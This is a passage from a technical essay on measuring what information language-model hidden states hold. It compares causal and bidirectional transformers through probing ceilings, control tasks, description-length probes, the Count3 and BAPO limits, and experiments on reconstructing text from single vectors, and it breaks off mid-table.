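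The chain of inequalities from the previous section does not carry over to V-information. For example, a causal model might compute D while a bidirectional encoder keeps C and K but never combines them. A linear probe would then get 1 bit from the causal state and nothing from the encoder's, although the encoder had access to at least as much text. So a linear probe on a bidirectional model does not give an upper bound for a linear probe on a causal one.

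One inequality does survive. If the probes in V can match the overall frequencies of the labels, as a softmax probe with a bias term can, then:

I_V(H_t → Y) ≤ I(H_t; Y) ≤ I(X≤t; Y)

The true prefix ceiling still limits every such probe. A researcher who trains an oracle has only an estimate of that ceiling.

### The estimate is too low

Suppose an oracle assigns probability q(Y | X) to the right answer. Its expected log loss, also called cross-entropy, has two parts:

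loss = H(Y | X) + error

The error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the oracle's. It is never negative, and it is zero only for a perfect oracle. Subtracting the loss from H(Y) gives:

H(Y) − loss = I(X; Y) − error

So an oracle's score is a lower estimate of the ceiling, not an upper bound on it. This is why Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe available, however complicated, to estimate mutual information.

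In the two-topic example, the first word indicates the right topic 80% of the time and carries 0.28 bits about it. Suppose an oracle has learned which topic each word indicates but is overconfident and gives that topic a probability of 95%. Its accuracy is still 80%, the best possible, but its log loss is 0.92 bits instead of 0.72, so it puts the ceiling at 0.08 bits. A probe that extracted 0.25 bits from a causal model would reach about three times this estimated ceiling.

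A difference between two oracles can be wrong in either direction. To measure future-only information, a researcher might subtract the score of a prefix-limited oracle from that of a full-sequence oracle. This gives:

measured difference = I(X>t; Y | X≤t) + prefix oracle's error − full-sequence oracle's error

In the two-word text, the true difference at the first word is 0.11 bits. If the prefix oracle is overconfident as above and the full-sequence oracle is perfect, the measured difference is 0.31 bits. If instead the full-sequence oracle has an error of the same size and the prefix oracle is perfect, the measured difference is −0.09 bits. Training one oracle more carefully than the other can by itself produce a large apparent effect of future context.

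The loss of a probe on a causal state has one more term. A decomposition by Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, becomes, in the notation used here:

loss = H(Y | X≤t) + I(X≤t; Y | H_t) + probe's error

The three terms in the loss are the ambiguity of the prefix, the information the state lost, and the probe's failure to use what is left. A low loss limits all three, but a high loss could come from any of them, so it does not show that the state lost information.

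An oracle's success is therefore stronger evidence than its failure. If a prefix-limited oracle predicts a property well on new text, the prefix contains the information needed to predict it. If the oracle fails, the information may be missing or the oracle may be too weak to use it. If a probe on a causal model beats the oracle, the probe's score is the better estimate of the ceiling, because the probe also uses only the prefix. The sensible estimate is the best score from any predictor restricted to the prefix, as long as the researcher chooses that predictor on separate data from the data used to report its score.

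Dividing by an estimated ceiling needs similar care. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) used a deep network to estimate that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits about its syntax tree. They report that a probe shaped like an attention head could extract 28.0 of those bits, or 90%, from BERT. Both bit counts are lower estimates, so the true percentage could be higher or lower.

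### Why an oracle may be weak

Limited data can make an oracle do worse than a much simpler predictor. Pimentel and colleagues tested this on part-of-speech tags in eleven languages, comparing multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. If BERT's states are unique, they also identify the word, so with ideal probes BERT would do at least as well as fastText. In six of the eleven languages it did no better, even though the researchers trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. For Turkish, with about 38,000 training words, they estimated 2.67 bits of information about the tag from BERT and 2.80 bits from fastText. Using BERT as the oracle for Turkish would therefore have set the ceiling below what fastText achieved without context.

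Xu and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of error. With high probability, V-information measured on a sample is close to its true value. For common families of predictors, the bound on the gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so four times the data roughly halves it. The bound is looser for more flexible families. It also applies only to the family chosen, so a million examples would establish very precisely that linear probes can extract nothing from C and K, but not what other families could extract.

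More data does not help if training itself goes wrong. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, found that transformers trained to reconstruct a text from a compressed vector did poorly when every position received the same copy of the vector, and far better when each position received a different slice. The information was present in both cases, so a researcher who had tried only the first design might have wrongly concluded that the vector did not contain the text.

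Differences in pretraining data can distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose the property is whether a person named in the prefix is a scientist. Given the same prefix, an encoder trained on that person's biography can classify them correctly when a causal model that wasn't trained on it cannot, so the gap has nothing to do with later words. The causal model can also have the advantage, because researchers often use an old, small encoder as the oracle for a much newer causal model, which may have been trained on far more text. The cleanest remedy is to train both models on the same data.

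### Was it the probe or the model?

An oracle should be as strong as possible, but a strong probe on a causal model may have learned the task on its own.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, a version of the random-label check. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. No language model could have learned these tags in training, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang tested this method on ELMo, a bidirectional model older than BERT, with 45 part-of-speech tags.

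| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained a tenth of a point on real tags and more than twenty points on random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a network by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably help.

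Pimentel and colleagues objected that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising is part of knowing a language. This is a good objection if the aim is to estimate a ceiling, because an oracle can memorise any amount provided that it works on new text. But if the claim is that a causal model has computed something, Hewitt and Liang's check is still useful, because a probe that can learn random tags almost perfectly needs very little information from the model.

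The score on random tags also depends on the model, since a probe must identify the word before it can recall the tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based method scored 74.48% on random tags, although another test had suggested that the method was especially good at limiting the probe's own contribution. The paper therefore doubted that random tags isolate that contribution.

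For causal models, the control should also account for position. Later states have longer prefixes, so a property may be more common or easier to predict at some positions than at others, and a probe could score well by detecting only position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. A probe that uses only position does equally well on real and shuffled labels. Probes for the real labels beat probes for the shuffled labels in all 50 cases at the layers studied.

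*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) studies a model trained on programs that steer a robot around a grid. In the control, the probe predicts where the robot would be if the commands meant something else. If the alternative meanings are at least as easy to learn, and the probe still does better on the real ones, the model's training must have contributed. This control is stronger than a random-label test, but it requires knowing the rules that produced the text, so it would be hard to apply to ordinary prose.

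### Counting the effort

A probe's accuracy does not measure the effort needed to achieve it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures that effort in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model's states for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in the shortest possible message. A good probe shortens the message because labels to which it assigns high probability need few bits. But Bob does not have the probe, so the bits needed to convey it must also be counted.

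One way to include that cost is the online code:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels with no compression.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses this probe to compress the next block, which takes the total to 0.2%.
4. They train again and continue, roughly doubling the total each time, until Bob has every label.

If the labels follow a simple pattern in the states, the probe learns it early and the remaining blocks take few bits to send. If the probe has to memorise words one by one, it predicts new blocks badly and the message is long. Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly. The number of bits this takes depends on how precisely the weights have to be specified. The variational code lengths for ELMo are below, in thousands of bits.

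| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Message, real tags | Message, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones, which makes no sense if accuracy measures linguistic knowledge. The message for random tags was nevertheless 64% longer. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher for random tags in eight, while the message was shorter for real tags in all ten. Message length also separated trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy did. In another experiment on part-of-speech tags, accuracy at layer 1 was 97.8% for trained ELMo and 95.7% for a version with random weights, while the online code took 192,000 and 294,000 bits respectively.

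Message length is a poor choice for estimating the ceiling. The saving it gives is at most the mutual information, and the bits needed to encode the probe reduce it further, so an estimate that was already too low would drop needlessly. It seems better to report held-out log loss for the oracle, and to add message length for the probe on the causal model.

### What one model adds to another

The difference between a causal state's score and an encoder's score can hide information that a probe can extract only from the encoder's state. Suppose a property has two independent parts of half a bit each, and the probe can extract one part only from the causal state and the other only from the encoder's state. Both states score half a bit, so the difference is zero.

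Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced, avoids this. It trains one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline and the new state together. The improvement estimates I_V(state → Y | baseline), the usable information that the state adds. Hewitt and colleagues' baseline was the model's input layer, which mostly reflects the identity of the word. By simple subtraction, ELMo's first layer added 0.20 bits about part of speech and its second added 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the second layer's apparent loss was information about the word itself, which is available from the input.

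The same method suits oracles. The causal state is the baseline, and the improvement from adding the encoder's state shows how much more that kind of probe can extract. Some of the improvement may come from later words, and some from information in the prefix that the probe could not extract from the causal state. To separate the two, a researcher could use the state of a good prefix-limited oracle as a second baseline. Any improvement that the full-sequence encoder still adds is more likely to come from later words.

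### Paying for side channels

Every ceiling so far depends on knowing exactly what the oracle receives. Santoso and colleagues explicitly assume that the answer has no extra route to the predictor. Researchers sometimes build such a route on purpose and then have to account for it.

To estimate how predictable text is, Badger and Neligeorge trained a causal decoder to predict each next token from the earlier tokens and a short code. An encoder produces the code by compressing the whole text, including the tokens that the decoder has to predict. The decoder's loss is lower than an ordinary causal model's, but the code may contain some of the answers, that is, information about the tokens being predicted.

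Their solution is to charge for the code as if someone had to send it. A receiver who has the code and the same decoder needs only enough further bits to correct the decoder's predictions. On average, the whole message cannot be shorter than the entropy of the text. So the honest figure per token is:

total = prediction loss + (n × b × ln 2) / T

where the code has n numbers of b bits each and the text has T tokens. The factor ln 2 converts bits to nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

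In the main setting, the code has 64 numbers and the text has 1,024 tokens. At 8 bits per number, the code is 512 bits long, or half a bit (0.347 nats) per token. The losses on full-length texts after training on 32.8 billion tokens were as follows.

| Model | Prediction loss | Charge for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | 2.549 | 0 | 2.549 |
| With whole-text code, 8 bits per number | 2.297 | 0.347 | 2.644 |
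| With whole-text code, 16 bits per number | 2.297 | 0.693 | 2.990 |

The model with the code had a loss 0.252 nats lower than the causal model's before counting the code, but 0.095 nats higher after counting it. Its loss was still falling faster than the causal model's, and Badger and Neligeorge predicted that it would overtake the causal model at about 46 billion tokens, even with the code counted.

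The need to count the information in the code is obvious when the code is larger. One model had to reconstruct 512 tokens from 1,024 numbers, and its prediction loss was only 0.3 nats, against 2.6 for a comparable causal model, because it was mostly copying the tokens from the code. Counting the code at 4 bits per number adds 5.54 nats per token.

The bit count also depends on how much the code can be rounded. The models trained with 16-bit numbers, so counting 8 bits per number is fair only if the decoder still works after rounding. In one test, simple rounding to 8 bits raised the loss from 2.402 to 2.982 or more, depending on the number format, while a more careful method raised it only to 2.441. Adding random noise during training made the code much less sensitive to rounding. With careful rounding, the loss of the best noise-trained version rose from 2.420 to 2.423.

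This accounting works for the average over a whole text but is much less useful for a property at one position. The encoder need not spread its 512 bits evenly, and Badger and Neligeorge point out that the code contributes an unknown amount to each prediction. In the earlier example, "The old man", only 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain about whether "man" is a noun or a verb. One leaked bit could remove all of it, and an allowance of even half a bit for leakage would exceed the quantity being measured. The only safe way to estimate a ceiling at a single word is to keep later tokens out of the oracle's input.

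## What a causal architecture can compute and store

An oracle that can't see later tokens gets the same input as a causal transformer, but it may still be a different kind of network. An encoder's success on a prefix shows that the prefix contains the information, but a causal transformer of the same size may be unable to compute it with any weights.

### The cost of starting again

A causal transformer keeps the keys and values from earlier positions and reuses them. When token n arrives, each layer compares one new query with n keys. An encoder has to start again and compare n queries with n keys. *ENTP* gives the cost of each new token for a model with L layers and vectors of length D, leaving out constant factors:

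| Cost of token n | Encoder fed one prefix at a time | Causal transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | n²DL | nDL |
| Memory kept from earlier tokens | none | nDL |
| Fresh memory | nD | D |

At the thousandth token, an encoder rerun on the whole prefix makes a million attention comparisons per layer, while a causal transformer makes a thousand. Over a text of n tokens, the time grows with n³ for the encoder and n² for the causal transformer. Two models with the same number of weights can therefore use very different amounts of computation, and some of an encoder's advantage on a prefix may come from the extra computation.

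### Neither architecture contains the other

With one layer, the encoder and a causal transformer of the same size are equivalent, because the last token attends to the whole prefix under either mask. From the second layer on, the last token reads earlier states that the two models have computed differently. *ENTP* proves that each architecture can then exactly compute some functions that the other cannot, even though the encoder has a larger computational budget.

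The proof uses a two-layer causal transformer whose inputs are single numbers. Each layer adds to every number the average of that number and all earlier ones. After one input x₁, the output is 4x₁. After a second input x₂, the output is (7x₁ + 9x₂)/4. With three inputs, the last output depends on the order of the first two, so an encoder that copied this model would need position values to tell those two positions apart.

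If the encoder adds 0 at position 1 and 1 at position 2, the inputs 5 and 4 both become 5. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, so the encoder's output after both inputs is the same as after the first. The causal transformer's output changes from 20 to 17.75. Other position values fail on other inputs, and adding layers to the encoder does not help.

A similar argument works in the other direction. It compares an encoder that does the same averaging over all its inputs with a causal transformer that adds the position values 0 and 1 to its inputs. The inputs 0 and −1 both become 0, so the causal transformer has the same output at both steps, while the encoder's output goes from 0 to −2.5. This half of the result does not cover causal transformers without position values.

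Both proofs allow any real number as an input and require an exact match on every sequence. In practice, tokens come from a finite vocabulary and an approximate match is enough. *ENTP* also cites a 2020 proof by Yun and colleagues that a large enough transformer can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, within a bounded range of inputs. So a much larger encoder may still be a sensible oracle, but an encoder of the same size is not a formal upper bound on a causal transformer. A higher score from the causal model therefore doesn't indicate an error. If the encoder scores higher, the causal architecture may be unable to match it even with perfect training.

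### Counting triplets

The theorems show that differences exist, but not that they matter for any task people care about. *ENTP* therefore proposes a task, Count3, on which encoders should do much better. Given n whole numbers, the task is to count the pairs whose sum with the last number is a multiple of n. A number may pair with itself, and the same two numbers in a different order are a separate pair. The answer, which is the count modulo n, becomes the next number in the sequence.

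In the sequence 1, 3, 2, 2, n is 4 and the last number is 2, so a pair qualifies if its sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. Only 1 + 1 and 3 + 3 do, so the next number is 2. The sequence is now 1, 3, 2, 2, 2, and a pair's sum must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The 1 can pair with any of the three 2s, in either order, which makes six pairs. Six modulo 5 is 1, so the next number is 1.

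Both the divisor and the last number change at every step, so work done for one step is of little use for the next. Checking all n² pairs gives the answer and takes little memory. A faster method is to make a table of the remainders and look up the partner each number needs, which takes about n operations and n units of memory. An encoder can rebuild the whole table at each step, but a causal transformer cannot update its earlier states for the new divisor.

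The formal claim is that a causal transformer of fixed width needs a number of layers proportional to n, while an encoder needs only a constant number. The encoder half is proved, but the causal half depends on a conjecture that every method needs either about n² steps after the last number arrives or about n units of memory specific to that n. The evidence is that the two methods above are consistent with the conjecture and that nobody involved knew a better one. Even if the conjecture is true, the result concerns growth as n increases and does not rule out a deep causal model that solves the task for 64 numbers.

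In the experiments, each sequence began with 16 random numbers from 0 to 63, and the Count3 rule generated the remaining 48. The training loss covered only those 48.

| Model | Result on Count3 |
|---|---|
| Small encoder | Near-perfect accuracy |
| BERT, fine-tuned one prefix at a time | Learned the task, faster than the small encoder |
| Small causal transformer | Failed |
| Causal transformer with bidirectional attention over the first 16 numbers | Slightly better, but failed |
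| Llama-3 8B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned with the program in the prompt | Struggled |

Llama-3 learned a version of Count3 with pairs instead of triplets from the same kind of prompt, so the prompt probably did not cause the failure on Count3. A small causal transformer also learned a version with three changes: the divisor was always 128, the first number took the place of the last, and the model only had to say whether a match existed. It got 99.92% of whole sequences right, compared with 99.50% for an encoder. These changes let a causal model reuse its earlier computations, so the failure on Count3 does not seem to come from triplets as such.

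Failed training runs cannot prove that no suitable weights exist, and Count3 was designed to favour encoders. The difference was much smaller on ordinary web text, where perplexity (the exponential of the log loss in nats) was 104.6 for the encoder and 110.5 for the causal model. Still, a prefix-limited encoder would put the ceiling near 100% for Count3, which a causal transformer of similar size may be unable to compute in one pass.

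### What reaches the last token

A result that a causal transformer computes at an early position still has to reach the position where the model uses it. The next-token prediction depends on the final layer's state at the last token, and attention builds that state from weighted averages.

Averaging can make different prompts almost indistinguishable. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves this for two prompts that differ only by one more copy of the last token. If the influence of position fades with distance, the final states of the two prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts grow, which the paper calls representational collapse.

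As a rough example, suppose attention gives every token the same weight. A 0 followed by 100 ones averages 0.9901, and a 0 followed by 101 ones averages 0.9902. Many language models use a 16-bit number format called bf16, which rounds both to 0.988, so no later layer can recover the difference.

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Google's open Gemma 7B model. In prompts asking for a count of ones, once the run reached about 50, adding another 1 changed the final state by an amount close to the rounding limit. When the digits varied, the states converged more slowly as the sequence grew. In a copying task, putting a comma after every third digit kept the states apart.

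They also found that Gemini 1.5's accuracy depended on a digit's position. When they asked it for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. They attribute this to over-squashing, a concept from research on graph neural networks. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, describes it as the loss or distortion of information when too much has to fit into a fixed-size vector.

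Barbero and colleagues derived an upper bound on how much the final state can change when one input token changes. The bound adds up all the routes from that token to the last position, weighting each route by the attention along it. Under a causal mask, a route can never move backwards, so late tokens have fewer routes. In a text of five tokens and a model with three attention layers, the counts are:

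| Routes to the last position from token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal transformer | 15 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Encoder | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Having more routes allows more influence but does not guarantee it, because the bound treats the attention weights as fixed and models usually learn to give recent tokens extra weight. Still, the table shows why an encoder and a causal transformer might lose different information from the same prefix.

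### A limit on communication

Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, asked how much information has to pass from one part of an input to another. They call their model a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. "Oracle" here means a component with unlimited computing power, not a trained network. The model cuts the input into two parts, at any point, and has three components:

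1. One function turns the first part into a summary of a bits. It has no access to the second part, because of the causal mask.
2. An attention function selects up to b individual tokens from the first part, and can use the second part to decide which ones.
3. A last function computes the answer from the summary, the selected tokens and the second part.

The answer must be right wherever the cut falls. A problem is easy if some fixed a and b are enough for inputs of every length, and hard otherwise.

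Looking up the item at a given position is easy because attention can select that one token. Deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros is hard because the summary has to convey the running count, which takes about 10 bits for a string of 1,000 digits and more for longer strings. Selecting more tokens only slightly reduces the number of bits needed, unless the selection covers nearly the whole input.

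Match3, a close relative of Count3, is also hard. The task is to decide whether any two earlier numbers and the last one sum to a multiple of some m. If b is fixed, the summary has to grow roughly in proportion to the input. The proof constructs more possible first parts than there are summaries, so two of them must share a summary. It also ensures that attention selects only tokens the two have in common, then picks a second part for which the right answers differ. The last function receives identical inputs in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. This is the same argument as for the causal state at "man", with the summary in place of the state.

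An encoder avoids the difficulty because every earlier position can read the last number and work out which partner it would need. The remaining task, finding a match for a single number, is easy. The BAPO result therefore supports the idea behind Count3 without relying on the same conjecture. It assumes instead that real models can pass on only a small, roughly constant amount of information. Schnabel and colleagues base this assumption on experiments in which GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini handled the easy problems but failed on fairly small instances of the hard ones.

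Causal models can get around the limit by writing intermediate tokens. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for Match3 that uses written reasoning as a scratchpad to turn the problem into a series of easy ones. The procedure takes a number of tokens proportional to the input length, and they prove that no fixed-bandwidth BAPO can solve Match3 with fewer, up to a constant factor. *ENTP* gives a program that lets a causal transformer solve Count3, also with a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the input length.

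Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on Match3, on comparing ones with zeros, and on finding whether a path connects two points in a network. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect up to the largest input size, 101, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in line with input size. So anyone who claims that a causal model cannot compute something should specify whether the model may write out reasoning before it answers.

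BAPO also has a loophole. If the input appears twice in a row, a one-bit summary is enough to solve any yes-or-no problem, because one side of any cut contains a complete copy and has unlimited computing power. Tomlinson and colleagues close the loophole by requiring that a BAPO with the same kind of limits can also compute the summary. The problems above keep their classification under this stricter rule. It seems safest to treat BAPO as a guide to which tasks need a lot of communication, not as a measurement of what a particular transformer can do.

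### How much text a decoder can rebuild from one state

A state might also fail to hold information that the model had no trouble computing or passing on. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, measured how much of a text a decoder can reconstruct from a single state. The test has three steps:

1. Train a model on some task, then freeze it.
2. Run the model on a text and keep only the final layer's state at the last token.
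3. Train a new decoder, usually of the same size, to reproduce the whole text from that one vector.

For comparison, Badger also trained autoencoders, in which an encoder that compresses a text into one vector and a decoder that rebuilds the text from that vector are trained together. The results below are for transformers with eight layers and 512-dimensional states.

| Training of the model that produces the vector | Length of text | Tokens recovered |
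|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, with its own decoder | 256 | 95.4% |
| Autoencoder, with its own decoder | 512 | 43.3% |
| Autoencoder, frozen, with a new decoder | 512 | 33.5% |
| Next-token prediction, frozen, with a new decoder | 512 | 5.0% |
| None, frozen, with a new decoder | 512 | 4.7% |

A 512-dimensional state can hold nearly all of a 256-token text when trained to do so. After next-token training, a decoder recovered barely more of the text from the state than from that of a network with random weights. A score near 5% may reflect little more than guessing common tokens.

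The lower score at 512 tokens does not necessarily mean the vector was full. Most of Badger's small models used a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, so each token takes at most 13 bits, and 512 tokens take at most about 6,700. A vector of 512 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 8,192 bits. Masked mixers, which replace attention with fixed learned weights, recovered 91.8% of tokens at this length, though their vectors were twice as wide.

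Badger argues that the score is low after next-token training because predicting one token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones. A causal transformer also does not have to copy those tokens into its last state, because attention can fetch information from their positions. A low score from the last state therefore does not mean that the model as a whole has lost the text.

A further experiment suggests that changing the training can fix most of this with little loss of next-token accuracy. Badger built models in which an encoder compresses each 256-token chunk of text into one vector, and a causal decoder uses these vectors to predict the next token. After ordinary next-token training, the models were 43.7% accurate at copying a passage, about the same as their 43.2% accuracy on ordinary text. When Badger also trained them to copy, copying accuracy rose to 86.1%, while accuracy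 on ordinary text fell only to 42.1%. In this copying test, the decoder also received the correct earlier tokens of the copy. When Badger trained and tested the models without those tokens, copying accuracy was 50.6%.

Badger also ran the reconstruction test on larger pretrained models. The table gives the percentage of tokens recovered from web text of four lengths.

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
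|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (bidirectional) | 40.2% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters (causal) | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters (causal) | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

The Llama and Qwen models were trained with more than a thousand times as much compute as the small transformers but did almost no better at 512 tokens. BERT's scores were about the same as theirs, so bidirectional attention alone does not put the text into one state. The kind of text mattered more. On mathematical web pages, the decoder recovered 72.3% of 16-token texts and 9.6% of 512-token texts from BERT's states.

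Reconstruction can also fail because the decoder is inadequate. The frozen autoencoder provides a partial check, because its vectors certainly contain much of the text. A new decoder recovered 33.5% from them, compared with 43.3% for the decoder trained alongside the encoder. The test therefore underestimates what a vector contains, though by much less than the gap between 33.5% and 5.0%. But the autoencoder's vectors were trained to be easy to decode. A next-token predictor's states might contain more of the text in a form that this decoder could not learn to use within Badger's budget of about 24 hours on an H100.

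### Different states, unrecoverable text

These results may seem to contradict the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely have different last-token states. If every state identifies its prompt, then it contains all the information in the prompt.

Their proof starts from the squared distance between the states for two prompts, as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong kind of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. A single setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states rules out the first case. For instance, if the prompts differ at an early token, an attention head that attends almost entirely to that position separates them. The states therefore coincide only on a set of weights with no volume. Training cannot bring the weights into this set, because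 a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of weights but cannot reduce its volume to zero.

None of this requires the states to be far apart, or the text to be easy to read from them. A state could work like a serial number, which identifies a book without making its words any easier to find. Badger separates three meanings of "invertible":

- Every possible output vector comes from exactly one input vector. Transformers do not have this property.
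- Every text in a finite collection gets a different vector. Practically all language models have this property.
- Someone can find a working procedure for getting the text back from the vector, at a reasonable cost. Badger's causal models failed this test.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved the second. They recovered prompts exactly from the states at every position, which let them find one token at a time. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a 20-token prompt needs at most about a million trials. They used gradients to choose good candidates, and the search took 28 seconds on average. With only the last state, the first token couldn't be checked separately, and trying whole prompts would mean searching through about 10⁹⁴ of them. They leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

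So the two findings are compatible. The last state almost surely determines the prompt, but the decoders Badger trained recovered at most a small part of a long prompt. In the terms of the previous section, the state's mutual information with the text is at its maximum, while its usable information is low.

Representational collapse is also consistent with the proof, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Collapse seems to be rare in ordinary prompts. In Nikolaou and colleagues' collision test, the smallest distance between two final-layer states in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62, compared with a collision threshold of one millionth. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among the results, which made more than 343 billion pairs per model. The collapse in Gemma involved long runs of the same token, which a sample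 of normal text would seldom include.

### Packing a text into one vector

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) tests how much text a single vector can hold when the model does not have to produce the vector itself. The researchers froze a language model, put one adjustable vector in front of its input, and used gradient descent to adjust the vector separately for each text until the model predicted that text. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for the model to predict 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy.

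They compare such results with a simple upper limit. A vector of d numbers with b bits each has d × b bits, and a token from a vocabulary of size |V| takes at most log₂|V| bits, so:

number of tokens ≤ (d × b) / log₂|V|

For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, d is 2,048, b is 16 and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the limit is about 1,931 tokens. On passages from books, the model predicted 426 more tokens correctly with the vector than without it, or 22% of the limit.

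Bits are a better measure of capacity here than tokens, because much of an ordinary text is predictable and the vector does not have to supply all of it. The maximum for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 1,568 tokens for books to 792 for random words, but the vector reduced the model's total log loss by about the same amount in both cases, 4,866 bits for books and 4,541 for random words.

The 99% figure applies only when the model is given the correct earlier tokens at every step, as in Kuratov and colleagues' test. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let models generate the text on their own from vectors of this kind. In one set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 99.1% with the correct earlier tokens and 0.4% without them. Nearly all the errors were in the first two tokens, and once the model had started wrong, it never returned to the text.

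To fix this, Tarasov and colleagues added tokens to the target one at a time, moving on only when the model could reproduce everything so far. This gave exact recovery of 1,438 tokens on average, so the large capacity is real. That capacity depends on both the vector and the model that reads it. When they cut pretrained models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them, the capacity fell, and removing more layers reduced it further.

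But the model could not use these vectors as it would use the text. Putting one in front of a prompt lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions, even when the prompt also included the original passage. When the model had to write its answers, performance collapsed almost completely. Blocking attention between the vector and other tokens in the early layers restored the model's abilities. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector steers the model into producing a particular string and does not encode the content in a form the model can use for anything else.

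It is also unclear whether a network could learn to produce such vectors. *CoRoVA* (2025), a project on code completion, tried to train a network to turn a text's encoding into its optimised vector. Separate optimisation runs on the same text could produce very different vectors, and a small change to a vector often made the model produce a completely different text. The network only memorised a small set of examples. The 1,568-token result is therefore a poor estimate of what a causal transformer could represent at one position. A gradient search with access to the whole text found the vector, whereas a causal transformer would have to compute it from the prefix in a single pass.

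## Comparing bidirectional and causal models on the same task

Researchers often give a bidirectional model and a causal model the same task and compare their scores. It is tempting to treat the difference as the value of seeing later tokens, but four things can contribute to it:

- Access: the bidirectional model can use tokens that come after the position in question.
- Computation: the two models process even the tokens they share differently, which seemed to decide the outcome on Count3 in *ENTP*.
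- Objective: encoders usually learn by guessing masked tokens, and causal models by predicting the next one.
- Data: the models may have trained on different texts, for different lengths of time or at different sizes.

Only access corresponds to future-only information. The table lists several ways of making the comparison and what each one holds fixed.

| What the researcher compares | Access | Computation | Objective | Data |
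|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two published models | Differs | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| An encoder and a causal model trained as a pair | Differs | Differs | Differs | Same |
| Two encoders, one with a causal phase in its training | Same | Same | Differs | Same |
| One architecture, with and without the causal mask | Differs | Differs | Same | Same |
| One causal model, given the text once or twice | Differs | Differs | Same | Same |
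| One oracle, given the whole text or only the prefix | Differs | Same | Same | Same |

### Models trained as pairs

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder and a causal model at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair had the same layers and trained on the same text, about 2 trillion tokens for all but the largest pair, which had a third as much. They differed in their attention masks and objectives. The encoder predicted only masked tokens, which made up 30% of the text for most of the training, while the causal model predicted every token. The causal model therefore had more than three times as many predictions to learn from.

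Weller and colleagues then trained each finished model on up to 50 billion more tokens with the other model's attention mask and objective. To convert the causal models, they used a procedure from LLM2Vec, a 2024 method for turning causal language models into encoders. The model attends in both directions and predicts each masked token from the hidden state at the previous position, because a causal model was trained to predict one token ahead.

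These results are for the models with 400 million parameters. In MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The retrieval score measures how well a model ranks search results. In WinoGender, a model identifies whom a pronoun refers to, and guessing gets 50%. The last column averages ten tasks that usually suit causal models.

| First training | Later training | MNLI | Retrieval | WinoGender | Generative tasks |
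|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | None | 91.3 | 42.2 | 70.3 | 48.2 |
| Encoder | Causal | 89.4 | 39.7 | 54.0 | 49.1 |
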